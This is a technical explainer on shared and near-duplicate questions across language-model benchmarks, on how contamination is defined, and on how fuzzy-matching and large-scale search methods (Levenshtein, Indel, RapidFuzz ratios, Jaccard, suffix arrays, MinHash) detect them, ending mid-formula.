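# Shared and near-duplicate questions across language-model benchmarks, and how fuzzy matching finds them

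## What does it mean for two benchmarks to overlap?

Researchers compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The MATH benchmark contains problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine. Both contain, word for word, a question that begins "If a=7 and b=13" and asks how many even positive integers are smaller than ab. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), a study that pooled 54 benchmarks into one collection called BenchHub, reported this duplicate.

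Two benchmarks, or two parts of one benchmark, overlap when they contain the same or nearly the same questions. When a question appears in both MATH and MMLU, counting a model's answer in both scores counts the same evidence about its mathematical ability twice. If the developer trained the model on one copy of the question, the other copy no longer tests anything new.

### Items, splits and scores

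An item is one question or task in a benchmark, together with its answer and any options or context. An MMLU item consists of a question, four options and the letter of the correct one. An item in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, consists of a question, its answer and a paragraph from Wikipedia.

Benchmark builders usually divide their items into splits. Developers may train a model on the training split, use the validation split to choose between versions of it, and publish its score on the test split. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls this division the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on, since developers can do anything with the training set as long as models are ranked on the test set. Some benchmarks add a small pool of worked examples for "few-shot" testing, in which the tester puts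 a few of them in the prompt before the real question.

The commonest score is accuracy, the share of test items that the model answers correctly. A model with 720 right answers out of 1,000 has an accuracy of 72%. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the same thing in terms of error:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, n is the number of test items, xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is its correct answer, and ℓ is a penalty. With a penalty of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, accuracy is 1 − R̂(f).

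People mainly use those 1,000 questions to estimate the expected error, which is the average penalty over the whole population of questions that the test items represent, including questions nobody has put to the model yet. Estimating it from items kept out of training is called the holdout method. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the hope behind the method, which is that the test set "will serve as a fresh sample".

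Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify inferring a model's expected error from its benchmark score. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The items must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. Training on test items violates the first condition. Duplicates violate the second, since a question that appears five times counts five times in the score. The three conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. Weaker versions can still support the inference, often with a wider margin of error, so a handful of repeated questions does not invalidate a score. The effect of overlap depends on both its amount and its kind.

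Keeping test data independent of the model is especially hard with language models. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) write that the designer of an evaluation generally used to choose both the training set and the test set, and could keep them apart. Now the model's developer chooses the training data, mostly from the web and often without publishing them, while someone else writes the test and often publishes it, so neither party sees both sets.

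### Duplicates, shared items and contamination

Three different relations go by names like "overlap" and "leakage", and they have different consequences.

A single benchmark can contain duplicates. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, audited TMMLU+, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in Traditional Chinese, most of them from Taiwan's national examinations. They found 821 groups of identical items, covering 1,720 of its 23,072 rows. Duplicates are expected because examiners reuse questions. Of the 629,343 raw items that Huang and colleagues extracted from fifteen years of the same examinations, 265,736 were reprints from an earlier year. In TMMLU+, 431 of the groups span more than one split. Of its 20,160 test items, 136 also appear verbatim outside the test split, 22 of them in the training split. A developer who trains only on the training split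 therefore still trains on some test items, and a few-shot prompt can include a test item with its answer.

Items can also belong to two benchmarks, as the question about a and b does. This can happen when both benchmarks draw on the same source. Huang and colleagues built their benchmark from the examinations that had supplied most of TMMLU+, and had to drop 2,948 matching items to keep the two separate. The overlap rate depends on which benchmark's items are the total, since 100 shared items are 10% of a benchmark with 1,000 items but 1% of one with 10,000. The BenchHub study therefore computes two rates for each pair of benchmarks A and B, the fraction of A's items that have a near-duplicate in B and the fraction of B's items that have one in A.

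Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close versions of them, in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues, who call it train-test overlap, describe three ways it happens. Web crawlers collect benchmarks from public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Many benchmarks are built from text that was already public, such as the Wikipedia articles used in SQuAD. Finally, people who test a model through its developer's servers send the developer the questions, and the developer may store them and later train on them.

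Researchers define contamination differently. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) count only leaks that give a signal about the correct answer to at least one test item. By this definition, training on test questions without the answers is generally not contamination, though they expect it to improve the score somewhat. Training on other examples of the same kind of task is not contamination either. Altered copies do count, including items that have been paraphrased ("noising"), had parts removed ("masking") or had something added ("augmenting"). One of their examples of augmenting is an open question that appears in the training data as a multiple-choice one. The MMLU version of the question about a and b is this kind of copy for a model tested on MATH, because MMLU offers options and MATH asks for a free answer.

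Shared items can turn into contamination without anyone having trained on the benchmark in question:

```
benchmark A goes into the training data
        ↓
the model learns A's items and their answers
        ↓
benchmark B contains some of A's items
        ↓
the test on B includes questions the model has already trained on
```

A model can be trained on items from benchmark B without anyone cheating. If benchmark A has a training split, developers are meant to train on it. Any items that split shares with B then enter the training data as part of A, even if the developer excludes every file of B. Only a search for the text of B's items would find them. How much they raise the model's score on B has to be measured by experiment.

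### Degrees of likeness

Two questions can be nearly the same in many different ways. The table lists invented items to compare with this one, which is also invented: "A ferry carries 40 cars per trip. How many trips does it need for 200 cars?" The answer is 5.

| Relation to the ferry item | The other item | Does knowing the answer 5 give the other answer away? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | The same words | Yes |
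| Near-duplicate | "A ferry carries 40 cars per trip. How many trips will it need for 200 cars?" | Yes, so long as the edit leaves the problem alone |
| Same source passage, different question | From a paragraph that also gives the ferry's 150 seats: "How many passengers can the ferry carry in three trips?" | No, though the passage itself may help |
| Paraphrase or translation | "Two hundred cars are waiting at a dock, and a boat has room for 40 at a time. How many crossings will clear the queue?" | Yes |
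| Same template, new numbers | "A ferry carries 30 cars per trip. How many trips does it need for 270 cars?" | No, but the method carries over |
| Same topic only | "A ferry covers 24 kilometres in two hours. What is its average speed?" | No |

Even the top row has exceptions. Huang and colleagues checked whether repeated questions in their examination papers always had the same official answer. Their program reported a disagreement in 27 of 31,312 groups, and in 14 of those 27 the question referred to a figure that the extracted text had lost. One such question asks which mode of ventilation the figure shows, and its copies had identical words but different figures. Shuffled options can also cause false disagreements. In TMMLU+, the same question can appear with its options in a different order, so that the right answer is B in one place and D in another. Comparing answers by letter produced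 321 false contradictions, whereas comparing them by text left a single real one. Having memorised the text of the answer would help a model with the second copy, but having memorised only "B" would not.

A near-duplicate is an item whose text differs from another's only by small edits, such as a changed comma, a swapped word or a different spelling. The definition concerns only the text, so near-duplicates can pose different problems. For example, changing 40 cars to 50 in the ferry question changes the answer to four trips. Usage of this term also varies. BenchHub tested its filter on "near-duplicates" made both by paraphrasing questions and by changing their numbers, so its use of the term covers three separate rows of the table.

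Two benchmarks can also overlap by asking different questions about the same source passage. Knowing the answer to one question doesn't help a model answer the other, but the passage may contain both answers. Having seen the passage helps most when the test withholds it and the model must answer from memory. A reading-comprehension test such as SQuAD supplies the passage with each question, so having seen it before should help less.

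A semantic duplicate poses the same problem as another item in different words, so that learning one is enough to solve the other. Paraphrases and translations are clear examples. This test of sufficiency comes from Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), who searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items related to programming tasks in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. Under their definition, the relation can hold in just one direction. For example, one training item asks for all the elements that two lists share, while the matching benchmark task asks only whether they share at least one. Anyone who can solve the training item can solve the benchmark task, but the reverse is not true. They therefore count a training item as a duplicate if it is more general than the test item, but solving only part of the test item is not enough.

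How broadly to define a duplicate is disputed, and the definition determines how much duplication a study reports. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort pairs they had already confirmed as duplicates into seven forms, from near-verbatim restatement to "identical algorithm, different problem statement". The last form, which is the loosest, made up 63.2% of 1,150 pairs from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 42.9% of 1,200 pairs from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Ordinary paraphrases in the same language made up 9.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 19.3% of the MBPP pairs. A reader who counts only rewordings as duplicates would have to exclude a large share of these pairs.

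The ferry question with new numbers is one of these disputed cases. Its answer is different, so a model that has only memorised "5" will get it wrong, but a model that has learned the method from one question can solve the other with the same division. The two would probably count as semantic duplicates under Spiesberger and colleagues' wording, though not under a stricter reading of "the same problem". Which reading fits depends on what the benchmark is for. Practice on other ferry questions is ordinary learning if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can divide, but it spoils a test of whether the model can work out a method it has never met.

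Sharing a topic is the weakest form of overlap, and there is some evidence that it is harmless. Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 on texts that resembled, but did not duplicate, items from MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries. Accuracy went from 66.0% to 68.6% with one set of texts and to 65.3% with another, changes within the margin of error.

### N-grams, embeddings and cosine similarity

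Two large benchmarks have too many pairs of items for anyone to read, so researchers need a score for how similar two texts are. Three terms come up often.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) or characters. "A ferry carries" and "ferry carries 40" are both 3-grams of words. The more n-grams two texts share, the more wording they have in common. The original ferry item shares nine of its fourteen 3-grams with the version that has new numbers and a different answer, and none with the paraphrase that has the same answer.

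An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a model computes from a text. The model is trained to place texts of similar meaning close together, whether or not they use the same words. A good embedding would put the ferry item and its paraphrase near each other.

Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) used it to compare each MMLU item with its nearest neighbour elsewhere in MMLU, and found a 95th percentile of 0.985. About one item in twenty therefore has another at least that close to it, which the study attributes to near-identical questions in MMLU's overlapping subjects. High similarity doesn't always mean that two questions are the same, because a question with one number changed can be a very close neighbour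 of the original.

Some researchers use "overlap" to mean similarity between whole benchmarks. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) measures "semantic-level overlap" by repeatedly drawing equal-sized samples of questions from each benchmark and comparing the samples as whole sets. It measures "performance-level overlap" by how closely the model rankings on two benchmarks agree. Two algebra tests by different teachers could score high on both measures without sharing a single question.

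## How does fuzzy matching score the likeness of two questions?

Fuzzy matching scores how alike two strings of text are and treats them as a match if the score passes a chosen threshold. It has four steps: cleaning up both texts, choosing which parts of the items to compare, computing the score, and applying the threshold. The choices at each step can turn a match into a non-match.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) takes an example of near-duplicates from PIQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about everyday physical tasks. Two questions ask how to close a cabinet. The correct solution is "push the door shut" for one and "shut the door" for the other. These solutions score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the function used to compare them.

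### Normalising the text

Normalisation removes differences in how a text is typed, so that they do not count as differences between questions. *Agents-as-Peers*, which compared 420 model-written questions with three benchmarks, has a fairly thorough recipe:

1. Break Unicode characters into a standard form. An "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two look the same on screen but not to a program.
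2. Replace curly quotation marks and typographic dashes with the plain keyboard ones.
3. Convert everything to lower case.
4. Delete the commands of LaTeX, the typesetting language in which most mathematics benchmarks write their formulas, along with the signs that mark where a formula begins and ends.
5. Replace every remaining character that is not a letter or digit with a space.
6. Reduce each run of spaces to one.

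With this recipe, `What is $\frac{1}{2}$ of 10?` and `What is 1/2 of 10?` both become `what is 1 2 of 10`, as they should. But "What is 3 + 2?" and "What is 3 − 2?" also become identical, because step 5 deletes the plus and minus signs, and every function described below would give them a perfect score. Keeping the operators would be safer for arithmetic.

Many researchers, including Bordt and colleagues, compute their scores with the Python package RapidFuzz. It does no normalisation unless the user asks for it. Several functions used to clean the text by default, but version 3.0.0 switched this off in April 2023, according to RapidFuzz's *Changelog*, so the same code can give different scores before and after that version. The old default, which Bachmann (2022) defines in *utils py*, converts the text to lower case, trims the ends and replaces non-alphanumeric characters with spaces. It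 has no step for LaTeX, so `\frac{1}{2}` leaves the word "frac" in the text.

A full stop can change the score. Both PIQA solutions end with one, so a function that compares whole words treats "shut." and "shut" as different words, and does the same with "door" and "door.", unless the text is cleaned first. The token-set ratio, explained below, is 1.00 for the cleaned solutions and 0.79 for the raw ones.

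### Choosing what to compare

The easiest approach is to join an item's question (often called the stem), answer, options and reading passage into one string, but this distorts the score in two ways.

Text that both items share raises the score. If two strings have an edit distance of d (the number of edits needed to turn one into the other) and the longer one has m characters, their similarity is 1 − d/m. Putting the same c characters in front of both leaves d unchanged but raises the similarity to 1 − d/(m + c). Two 100-character questions that follow the same 900-character passage will therefore score at least 0.90, however different the questions are. Adding their shared goal, "how do you close a cabinet", to both PIQA solutions raises their score from 0.50 to 0.80. The increase is partly justified because the items have the same goal, but a single score of 0.80 doesn't show that the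 goals are identical and the solutions only half alike.

The score drops when one item contains text that the other lacks. For example, a 60-character question scores 0.50 against a copy of itself followed by 60 characters of answer options. *Agents-as-Peers* therefore compares only the question stems and leaves the options for human readers to look at.

Comparing only the stems can miss some overlap. Bordt and colleagues point out that the context of one benchmark question can contain the answer to another, for instance when both come from the same document. They trained models on some benchmark questions and tested them on others, so they ran the matching on the correct options to check whether the training text gave away a test answer. But comparing only the answers can produce false matches when the answers are short, because many unrelated questions have the answer "5".

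Comparing each field separately avoids most of this. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for the model of that name, describes Decon, a tool that searches training data for benchmark items. Its definition of contamination starts with benchmarks that have only a question, then extends to those that also have an answer, a passage or both, and treats these as separate components.

The same problem arises when researchers compare a benchmark with training data. Bordt and colleagues scored each benchmark question by the length of the longest run of characters it shared with a large collection of web text, divided by the length of the question. Many of the long matches for BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions about passages, were in the passages, which are the same for every answer option. Such a match doesn't necessarily mean the web text reveals the answer. For one science question about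 building an icehouse, the web text contained the whole question and all four options, but the matching excerpt didn't mark the right one.

### Levenshtein distance

The Levenshtein distance is the best-known measure of how far apart two strings are. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965.

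A program finds it by solving the problem for short beginnings of the strings and working up. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of string a and the first j characters of string b. Then:

```
D(i, 0) = i
D(0, j) = j

D(i, j) = the smallest of
    D(i−1, j) + 1          delete the i-th character of a
    D(i, j−1) + 1          insert the j-th character of b
    D(i−1, j−1) + cost     keep or substitute a character

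cost = 0 if the two characters are the same, otherwise 1
```

The first two lines cover the case where one string is empty, when the only thing to do is delete or insert everything. Here is the full table for turning "shut" into "push":

| | (empty) | p | u | s | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| s | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| h | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| u | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
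| t | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The bottom-right cell is the answer, 4. One way to turn "shut" into "push" in four edits is to insert "p" and "u" at the front, keep "sh", and delete "u" and "t".

Turning "shut the door" into "push the door shut" takes four edits to change the first word to "push" and five more to insert a space and the four letters of "shut" at the end, so the distance is 9.

The table has one cell for each pair of characters, so the work grows with the product of the two lengths. The two solutions have 13 and 18 characters, so their table has 234 cells. Each pair of 500-character questions needs a table of 250,000 cells.

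A distance of 9 is large for two short phrases and tiny for two long paragraphs, so researchers usually divide by length. The common choice, also the one in RapidFuzz's *levenshtein_normalized_distance* (2026), is to divide by the length of the longer string:

similarity = 1 − distance / max(m, n) = 1 − 9/18 = 0.50

Some studies set their threshold on distance, so matches fall below it, and others set it on similarity, so matches fall above it. Bordt and colleagues, for example, removed questions when the length-normalised distance fell below a threshold.

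### Indel similarity

Indel distance allows insertions and deletions but no substitutions, so replacing one letter with another counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion. In Levenshtein distance, the same replacement counts as one.

RapidFuzz's *Indel_impl.hpp*, the part of the package's source code that computes it, starts from the longest common subsequence (LCS). This is the longest string of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. For the PIQA solutions it is "sh the door", with 11 characters. Everything outside the LCS must be deleted from one string or inserted from the other, so:

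distance = m + n − 2 × LCS = 13 + 18 − 22 = 9

similarity = 1 − distance / (m + n) = 1 − 9/31 = 0.71

The Indel distance is 9, the same as the Levenshtein distance, because the shortest sequence of edits between these strings needs no substitutions. The scores differ, 0.71 for Indel and 0.50 for Levenshtein, only because Indel divides the distance by the sum of the lengths instead of the longer length.

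Indel and Levenshtein similarity are easy to confuse. The basic function in RapidFuzz, `ratio`, computes Indel similarity, but someone who reads that a study used "fuzzy matching" may well assume Levenshtein. RapidFuzz's documentation page on Indel distance adds to the confusion by describing the normalised version as "a normalized levenshtein similarity" and then giving the Indel formula. Mistaking one measure for the other would change the PIQA pair's score by 21 percentage points.

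*OpenThoughts* (2025), a paper on assembling training data for reasoning models, treats an Indel similarity of 75% between a training sample and an evaluation sample as contamination. The two PIQA solutions would fall just short of that threshold. "East" and "west" would reach it, because the shared subsequence "est" accounts for 6 of their 8 combined letters, although their Levenshtein similarity is only 0.50. Short strings are a problem for any of these scores because changing one letter lowers the Levenshtein similarity of a three-letter answer by a third but that of a 100-letter question by only 1%, and two short words can have many letters in common by chance.

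### Token-sort, token-set and partial ratios

All of the functions above compare text from left to right, so moving a word can make two questions score as much less alike. RapidFuzz has several variants that change the text used in the Indel comparison. Its scores run from 0 to 100, rescaled here to 0 to 1.

The token-sort ratio puts the words of each string in alphabetical order before comparing them. "Shut the door" becomes "door shut the", and "push the door shut" becomes "door push shut the". All 13 characters of the shorter string now appear in the same order in the longer one, so the score is 26/31, or 0.84. It is below 1 only because of the extra word "push".

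The token-set ratio goes further and reduces each string to its set of different words, which also discards repetitions. RapidFuzz's *fuzz_impl.hpp*, the source file for these functions, splits the words into three groups: those in both strings, those only in the first, and those only in the second. If there are shared words and one string has no words of its own, the score is 1.00 at once. This is what happens here, since "shut", "the" and "door" all occur in "push the door shut". Otherwise the function makes three comparisons and returns the highest score:

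```
shared words + words only in a   against   shared words + words only in b
shared words                     against   shared words + words only in a
shared words                     against   shared words + words only in b
```

Because of the rule for subsets, the token-set ratio can give a short text a very high score against a much longer one. In one of RapidFuzz's examples, "fuzzy was a bear" gets a perfect score against "fuzzy was a bear but not a dog". *Agents-as-Peers* switched to token-sort because token-set produced too many false matches with short benchmark questions.

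The partial ratio measures how well the shorter string matches the most similar part of the longer one. It slides a window the length of the shorter string along the longer one, and also tries some shorter windows at the two ends. It computes the Indel similarity for each window and keeps the highest. For the PIQA pair, the best window is "push the door", which shares 11 of its 13 characters with "shut the door", so the score is 22/26, or 0.85.

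Bordt and colleagues' other example of near-duplicates shows where the partial ratio is useful. It comes from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. The correct texts of two items describe the same person riding a board behind a kite, but one has an additional sentence at the end. After normalisation, the texts have 137 and 192 characters. Their Levenshtein similarity is 0.71 and their Indel similarity is 0.83, but their partial ratio is 1.00 because the longer text contains all of the shorter one.

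The partial ratio can miss the best alignment when both strings are long. According to RapidFuzz's documentation, if the shorter string has more than 64 characters, the function only tries alignments that start at one of the longest common substrings. Many benchmark questions have more than 64 characters.

RapidFuzz can also combine the two ideas in a partial token-set ratio, but this is close to useless for comparing questions because RapidFuzz's code returns 1.00 whenever the two strings share a word, even "the".

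### Jaccard similarity

Jaccard similarity compares sets of pieces instead of counting edits. After cutting each text into pieces, one divides the number of different pieces that both texts contain by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The pieces can be single words or runs of consecutive words or characters (n-grams), and this choice can change the score a lot. The PIQA solutions share three of their four different words, for a score of 0.75. With runs of two words, the score drops to 0.25 because they share only "the door" out of four runs. With runs of three words, the score is 0.

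Comparing character n-grams gives partial credit for words that are similar but not identical. "Shut the door" has 11 runs of three characters, counting spaces, and "push the door shut" has 16. They share nine, including "shu", "hut" and "doo", so there are 11 + 16 − 9 = 18 distinct runs, and the Jaccard similarity is 9/18, or 0.50. The Levenshtein similarity is the same here only by coincidence. Jaccard similarity is popular for large collections because a hashing method called MinHash can estimate it with little computation.

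Extra text lowers the score when the divisor is the union. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a language model from Microsoft, gives an algorithm that divides by the size of the smaller set instead. With that divisor, the same character runs would score 9/11, or 0.82. Phi-4's algorithm uses longer runs, though. It first checks whether the training text shares any 13-gram with a benchmark, ignoring common phrases on an allowed list, and marks the text as contaminated if it does. Otherwise, it computes the share of matching 7-grams and compares that with a threshold.

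Common phrases also distort Jaccard similarity, because "which of the following" counts as much as the name of a rare disease. Decon, the tool in *Olmo 3*, reduces this problem by weighting each n-gram by its inverse document frequency, so n-grams found in fewer documents count for more. It computes overlap by adding the weights of the matching n-grams.

### The same pair under different functions

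The table compares "shut the door" with the PIQA solution and with three invented variations: one missing a letter, one with the words reordered, and one with extra words at the end. All scores are for normalised text.

| Function | push the door shut | shut the dor | the door shut | shut the door of the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein similarity | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Indel similarity | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
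| Token-sort ratio | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Token-set ratio | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partial ratio | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard, words | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Jaccard, three-character runs | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

A claim that two questions are "80% similar" is therefore meaningful only if the reader knows which function produced the score. At a threshold of 0.80, the PIQA solutions match under the token-sort, token-set and partial ratios but not under the other four functions. The score also depends on which text was compared and how it was normalised, as the shared goal and the full stops showed.

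Each function has a weakness that shows up in one of the columns. Word-level Jaccard handles typos badly because it treats a misspelt word as a different word. Levenshtein similarity drops sharply when words change places, even if the words are all the same, as in "the door shut" and "shut the door". The partial ratio tolerates additions at the ends, while token-set tolerates them anywhere, which is also why token-set finds so many false matches.

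A user can set the threshold in RapidFuzz by giving its scoring functions a minimum score. This saves time because the program can stop comparing two questions early if they can't reach the minimum. Any pair below the minimum gets a score of 0, even if it only just missed, so averaging the scores would be a mistake.

### One digit or one "not"

None of these functions weights characters by how much they affect a question's meaning. For example, the invented questions "Which of the following is a mammal?" and "Which of the following is not a mammal?" have a Levenshtein similarity of 0.89, an Indel similarity of 0.94 and a token-set ratio of 1.00, yet any option that answers one correctly is wrong for the other. Their partial ratio, 0.88, is lower than their Indel similarity because the extra word is in the middle.

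One of the model-written questions in *Agents-as-Peers* asked who won the 2024 United States presidential election. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers, asks who won the 2032 election. The two questions have a token-sort ratio of 0.87, which is below 1 partly because one uses "United States" and the other "U.S." Unlike the 2024 question, the TruthfulQA question is deliberately unanswerable.

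A one-character change leaves the score even closer to 1 when the question is longer. The ferry question from the first section has 73 characters after normalisation. Changing its 40 cars to 50 changes the answer but only one character, so Levenshtein and Indel similarity are both 0.99. The two PIQA solutions say the same thing but score only 0.50 and 0.71, so no threshold on either function would accept the PIQA pair and reject the ferry pair.

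Searching for shared runs of 13 words gives the opposite result. The ferry question has 16 words, so it contains four such runs, all of which include the number 40. After the change, the two versions have no 13-word run in common, so the search correctly does not flag the pair. But it would also miss a true duplicate with a typo in the same place.

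## How can every question be compared with every other?

Comparing every question in a set of n with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. The seven benchmarks that Bordt and colleagues pooled had 122,471 questions in the splits they used, which makes about 7.5 billion pairs. The roughly 44,000 questions left after they removed near-duplicates still make about 968 million pairs. The number of comparisons between two benchmarks is the product of their sizes, so comparing the pool's 10,042 HellaSwag questions with its 14,042 MMLU questions takes 141 million.

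Ten times as many items make about a hundred times as many pairs. Leskovec (2025), in slides for a Stanford course on mining massive datasets, calculates that a computer doing a million comparisons a second would need about five days to compare every pair in a million documents, and more than a year for ten million. At that rate, the 968 million pairs would take 16 minutes, so comparing every question with every other is workable for a handful of benchmarks.

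Edit distance is too slow to be workable for comparing questions with training data. Bordt and colleagues used it to find near-duplicates among their questions, but their program was too slow to match the questions against 100 billion tokens of web text, so they looked for the longest common substring instead. If a token averages four characters, the web text has about 400 billion characters, and searching it for one 200-character question means filling a Levenshtein table with 80 trillion cells. At a billion cells a second, one processor would need more than a century to search for all 44,000 questions.

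### A cheap search, then an exact score

The usual solution is to run a fast search for candidate pairs, then compute an exact score, such as edit distance or Jaccard similarity, only for those. If the search proposes one million of the 968 million pairs, this cuts the number of exact comparisons to about a thousandth.

The exact score can reject a bad candidate, but it can't recover a pair that the search missed. The search should therefore return many candidates, even if most turn out to be unrelated.

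The search that needs the least computation uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number and always gives the same number for the same text. A program computes one number per question and groups questions with equal numbers, which finds identical texts without comparing every pair. Changing one character gives an unrelated number, so this method finds only exact copies.

RealNews is a collection of 31 million news articles. Its creators had removed articles whose first 100 characters produced the same hash, but in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) still found that 13.63% of its training examples were near-duplicates. They searched RealNews and three other text collections using suffix arrays and MinHash, two of the methods described below.

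### Inverted n-gram indexes

An inverted index works like the index of a book. For every n-gram, it lists the items that contain it. To find candidates for a new text, a program looks up each of the text's n-grams and collects the items listed there, which leaves out any item that shares no n-gram with the text.

The length of the n-grams determines which pairs the index can find. A search for 13-word runs misses the 16-word ferry question when its 40 cars become 50, as the previous section showed. The same change breaks only four of the question's twelve 5-word runs, so an index of 5-grams would still return the pair. In general, if k words of an L-word question change, at least one run of (L − k)/(k + 1) words, rounded up, stays intact. With one change in 16 words, that run is eight words long, so an index of n-grams of eight words or fewer will return the pair wherever the change falls.

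Short n-grams can produce too many candidate pairs. Thousands of questions contain "which of the following", and each would become a candidate for all the others. Programs therefore often ignore very common n-grams or give them less weight. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination*, the documentation for a tool that removes benchmark text from training data, describes a maximum n-gram size of 13 and an adjustable limit on the number of matches, set to 10 by default.

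To search training data for benchmark questions, it makes sense to index the benchmarks, because they are much smaller. The index then fits in memory, and the program can read through the training data once, looking up n-grams as it goes.

### Suffix arrays and FM-indexes

A suffix array finds repeated text of any length, so nobody has to choose n in advance. It lists every suffix of a text (the part from some position to the end) in alphabetical order. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with "banana":

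| Suffix, in alphabetical order | Starts at position |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

A suffix array lists every suffix of a text in alphabetical order, which groups together the suffixes that begin with the same string. In "banana", the string "ana" occurs at positions 2 and 4, so the suffixes "anana" and "ana" are next to each other in the list. A program can join all the benchmark items into one long text, build its suffix array, and read through the array once, noting neighbours that begin with the same long string.

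Sorting also makes it quick to look up a particular string, because all its occurrences form one block. The program checks whether the string comes before or after the middle entry of the list, then repeats this with the remaining half. Finding one end of the block among 400 billion positions takes about 39 steps.

Lee and colleagues built a suffix array for C4, a 350-gigabyte collection of web pages, in under 12 hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. The array took up 1.5 terabytes. Removing the duplicates then took less than an hour. They counted a shared run of at least 50 tokens as a duplicate. They chose that length by inspecting matches of 25 tokens, finding no false positives, and doubling the length to be safe.

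That threshold would not suit most benchmark questions. One of the four collections, LM1B, consists of single sentences, and 90% of them have fewer than 50 tokens, so even identical copies of these could not count as duplicates. The ferry question is also far too short to reach the threshold.

An FM-index supports the same searches in less space. For each suffix in the sorted list, it mainly stores the character that comes before that suffix in the text, instead of the suffix's position. It finds a string by working backwards from the last letter. To find "ana" in "banana", it starts with the three suffixes that begin with "a". Two of them have an "n" before them, which gives two occurrences of "na". Both of those have an "a" before them, so "ana" occurs twice.

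*Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses an FM-index to search internet-scale text for benchmark items. Its "find" operation gives the range of the sorted list in which the string occurs, "locate" turns that range into positions in the original text, and "reconstruct" recovers the surrounding passage. A researcher can then check whether the passage reveals the answer.

Suffix arrays and FM-indexes find only exact matches, so one typo in the middle of a question cuts the longest match roughly in half.

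### TF-IDF shortlists

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) weights each word in an item by multiplying the number of times it occurs there by a measure of how rare it is across all items. A common measure of rarity is ln(N/d), where N is the number of items and d is the number that contain the word. If "the" occurs in 9,000 of 10,000 questions and "ferry" in five, their rarity values are 0.11 and 7.6, so sharing "ferry" is much stronger evidence that two questions match than sharing "the".

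Each question's weights form a vector with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. For each question, a program ranks the other questions by the cosine similarity of their vectors to its own and keeps the top few. With a shortlist of 20 for each of 44,000 questions, the program computes the exact score for at most 880,000 pairs, or 0.09% of all possible pairs.

TF-IDF ignores word order, so "shut the door" and "the door shut" look identical. A fixed-length shortlist can also be too short. If a question has 50 near-copies, a list of 20 leaves out at least 30 of them, though grouping the pairs afterwards may still put them all in the same group.

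### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts from short summaries of them. Andrei Broder published it in 1997, and the search engine AltaVista used it to remove duplicate web pages from its results.

The program first cuts each text into a set of overlapping n-grams, a step the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* calls "shingling". If all possible n-grams are then put in a random order, the chance that the same n-gram comes first in two sets equals the sets' Jaccard similarity.

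The two PIQA solutions from the previous section, "shut the door" and "push the door shut", show why. Together they contain 18 different three-character runs, nine of which occur in both. Each of the 18 is equally likely to come first in the random order. If the first is one of the nine shared runs, it comes first in both sets. If it belongs to only one set, the other set must have a different first run. The chance that both sets have the same first run is therefore 9/18, or |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

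In practice, a hash function replaces the random order. The program hashes every n-gram in a set and keeps the smallest value, called the minimum hash. The minimum hashes of two texts either match or don't, so a single pair gives a poor estimate of similarity, and the program repeats the process with, say, 100 different hash functions. The resulting list of 100 minimum hashes is the text's signature. The share of positions at which two signatures match estimates the Jaccard similarity of the two n-gram sets. For a true similarity of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05.

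Signatures make each comparison faster, but there are still 968 million pairs to compare. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) avoids most of these comparisons. It cuts each signature into b bands of r hashes and puts texts in the same bucket if all r hashes in a band agree. Two texts become a candidate pair if they share a bucket for at least one band.

For two texts with Jaccard similarity s, the probability follows in four steps:

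```
all r hashes in one band agree        s^r
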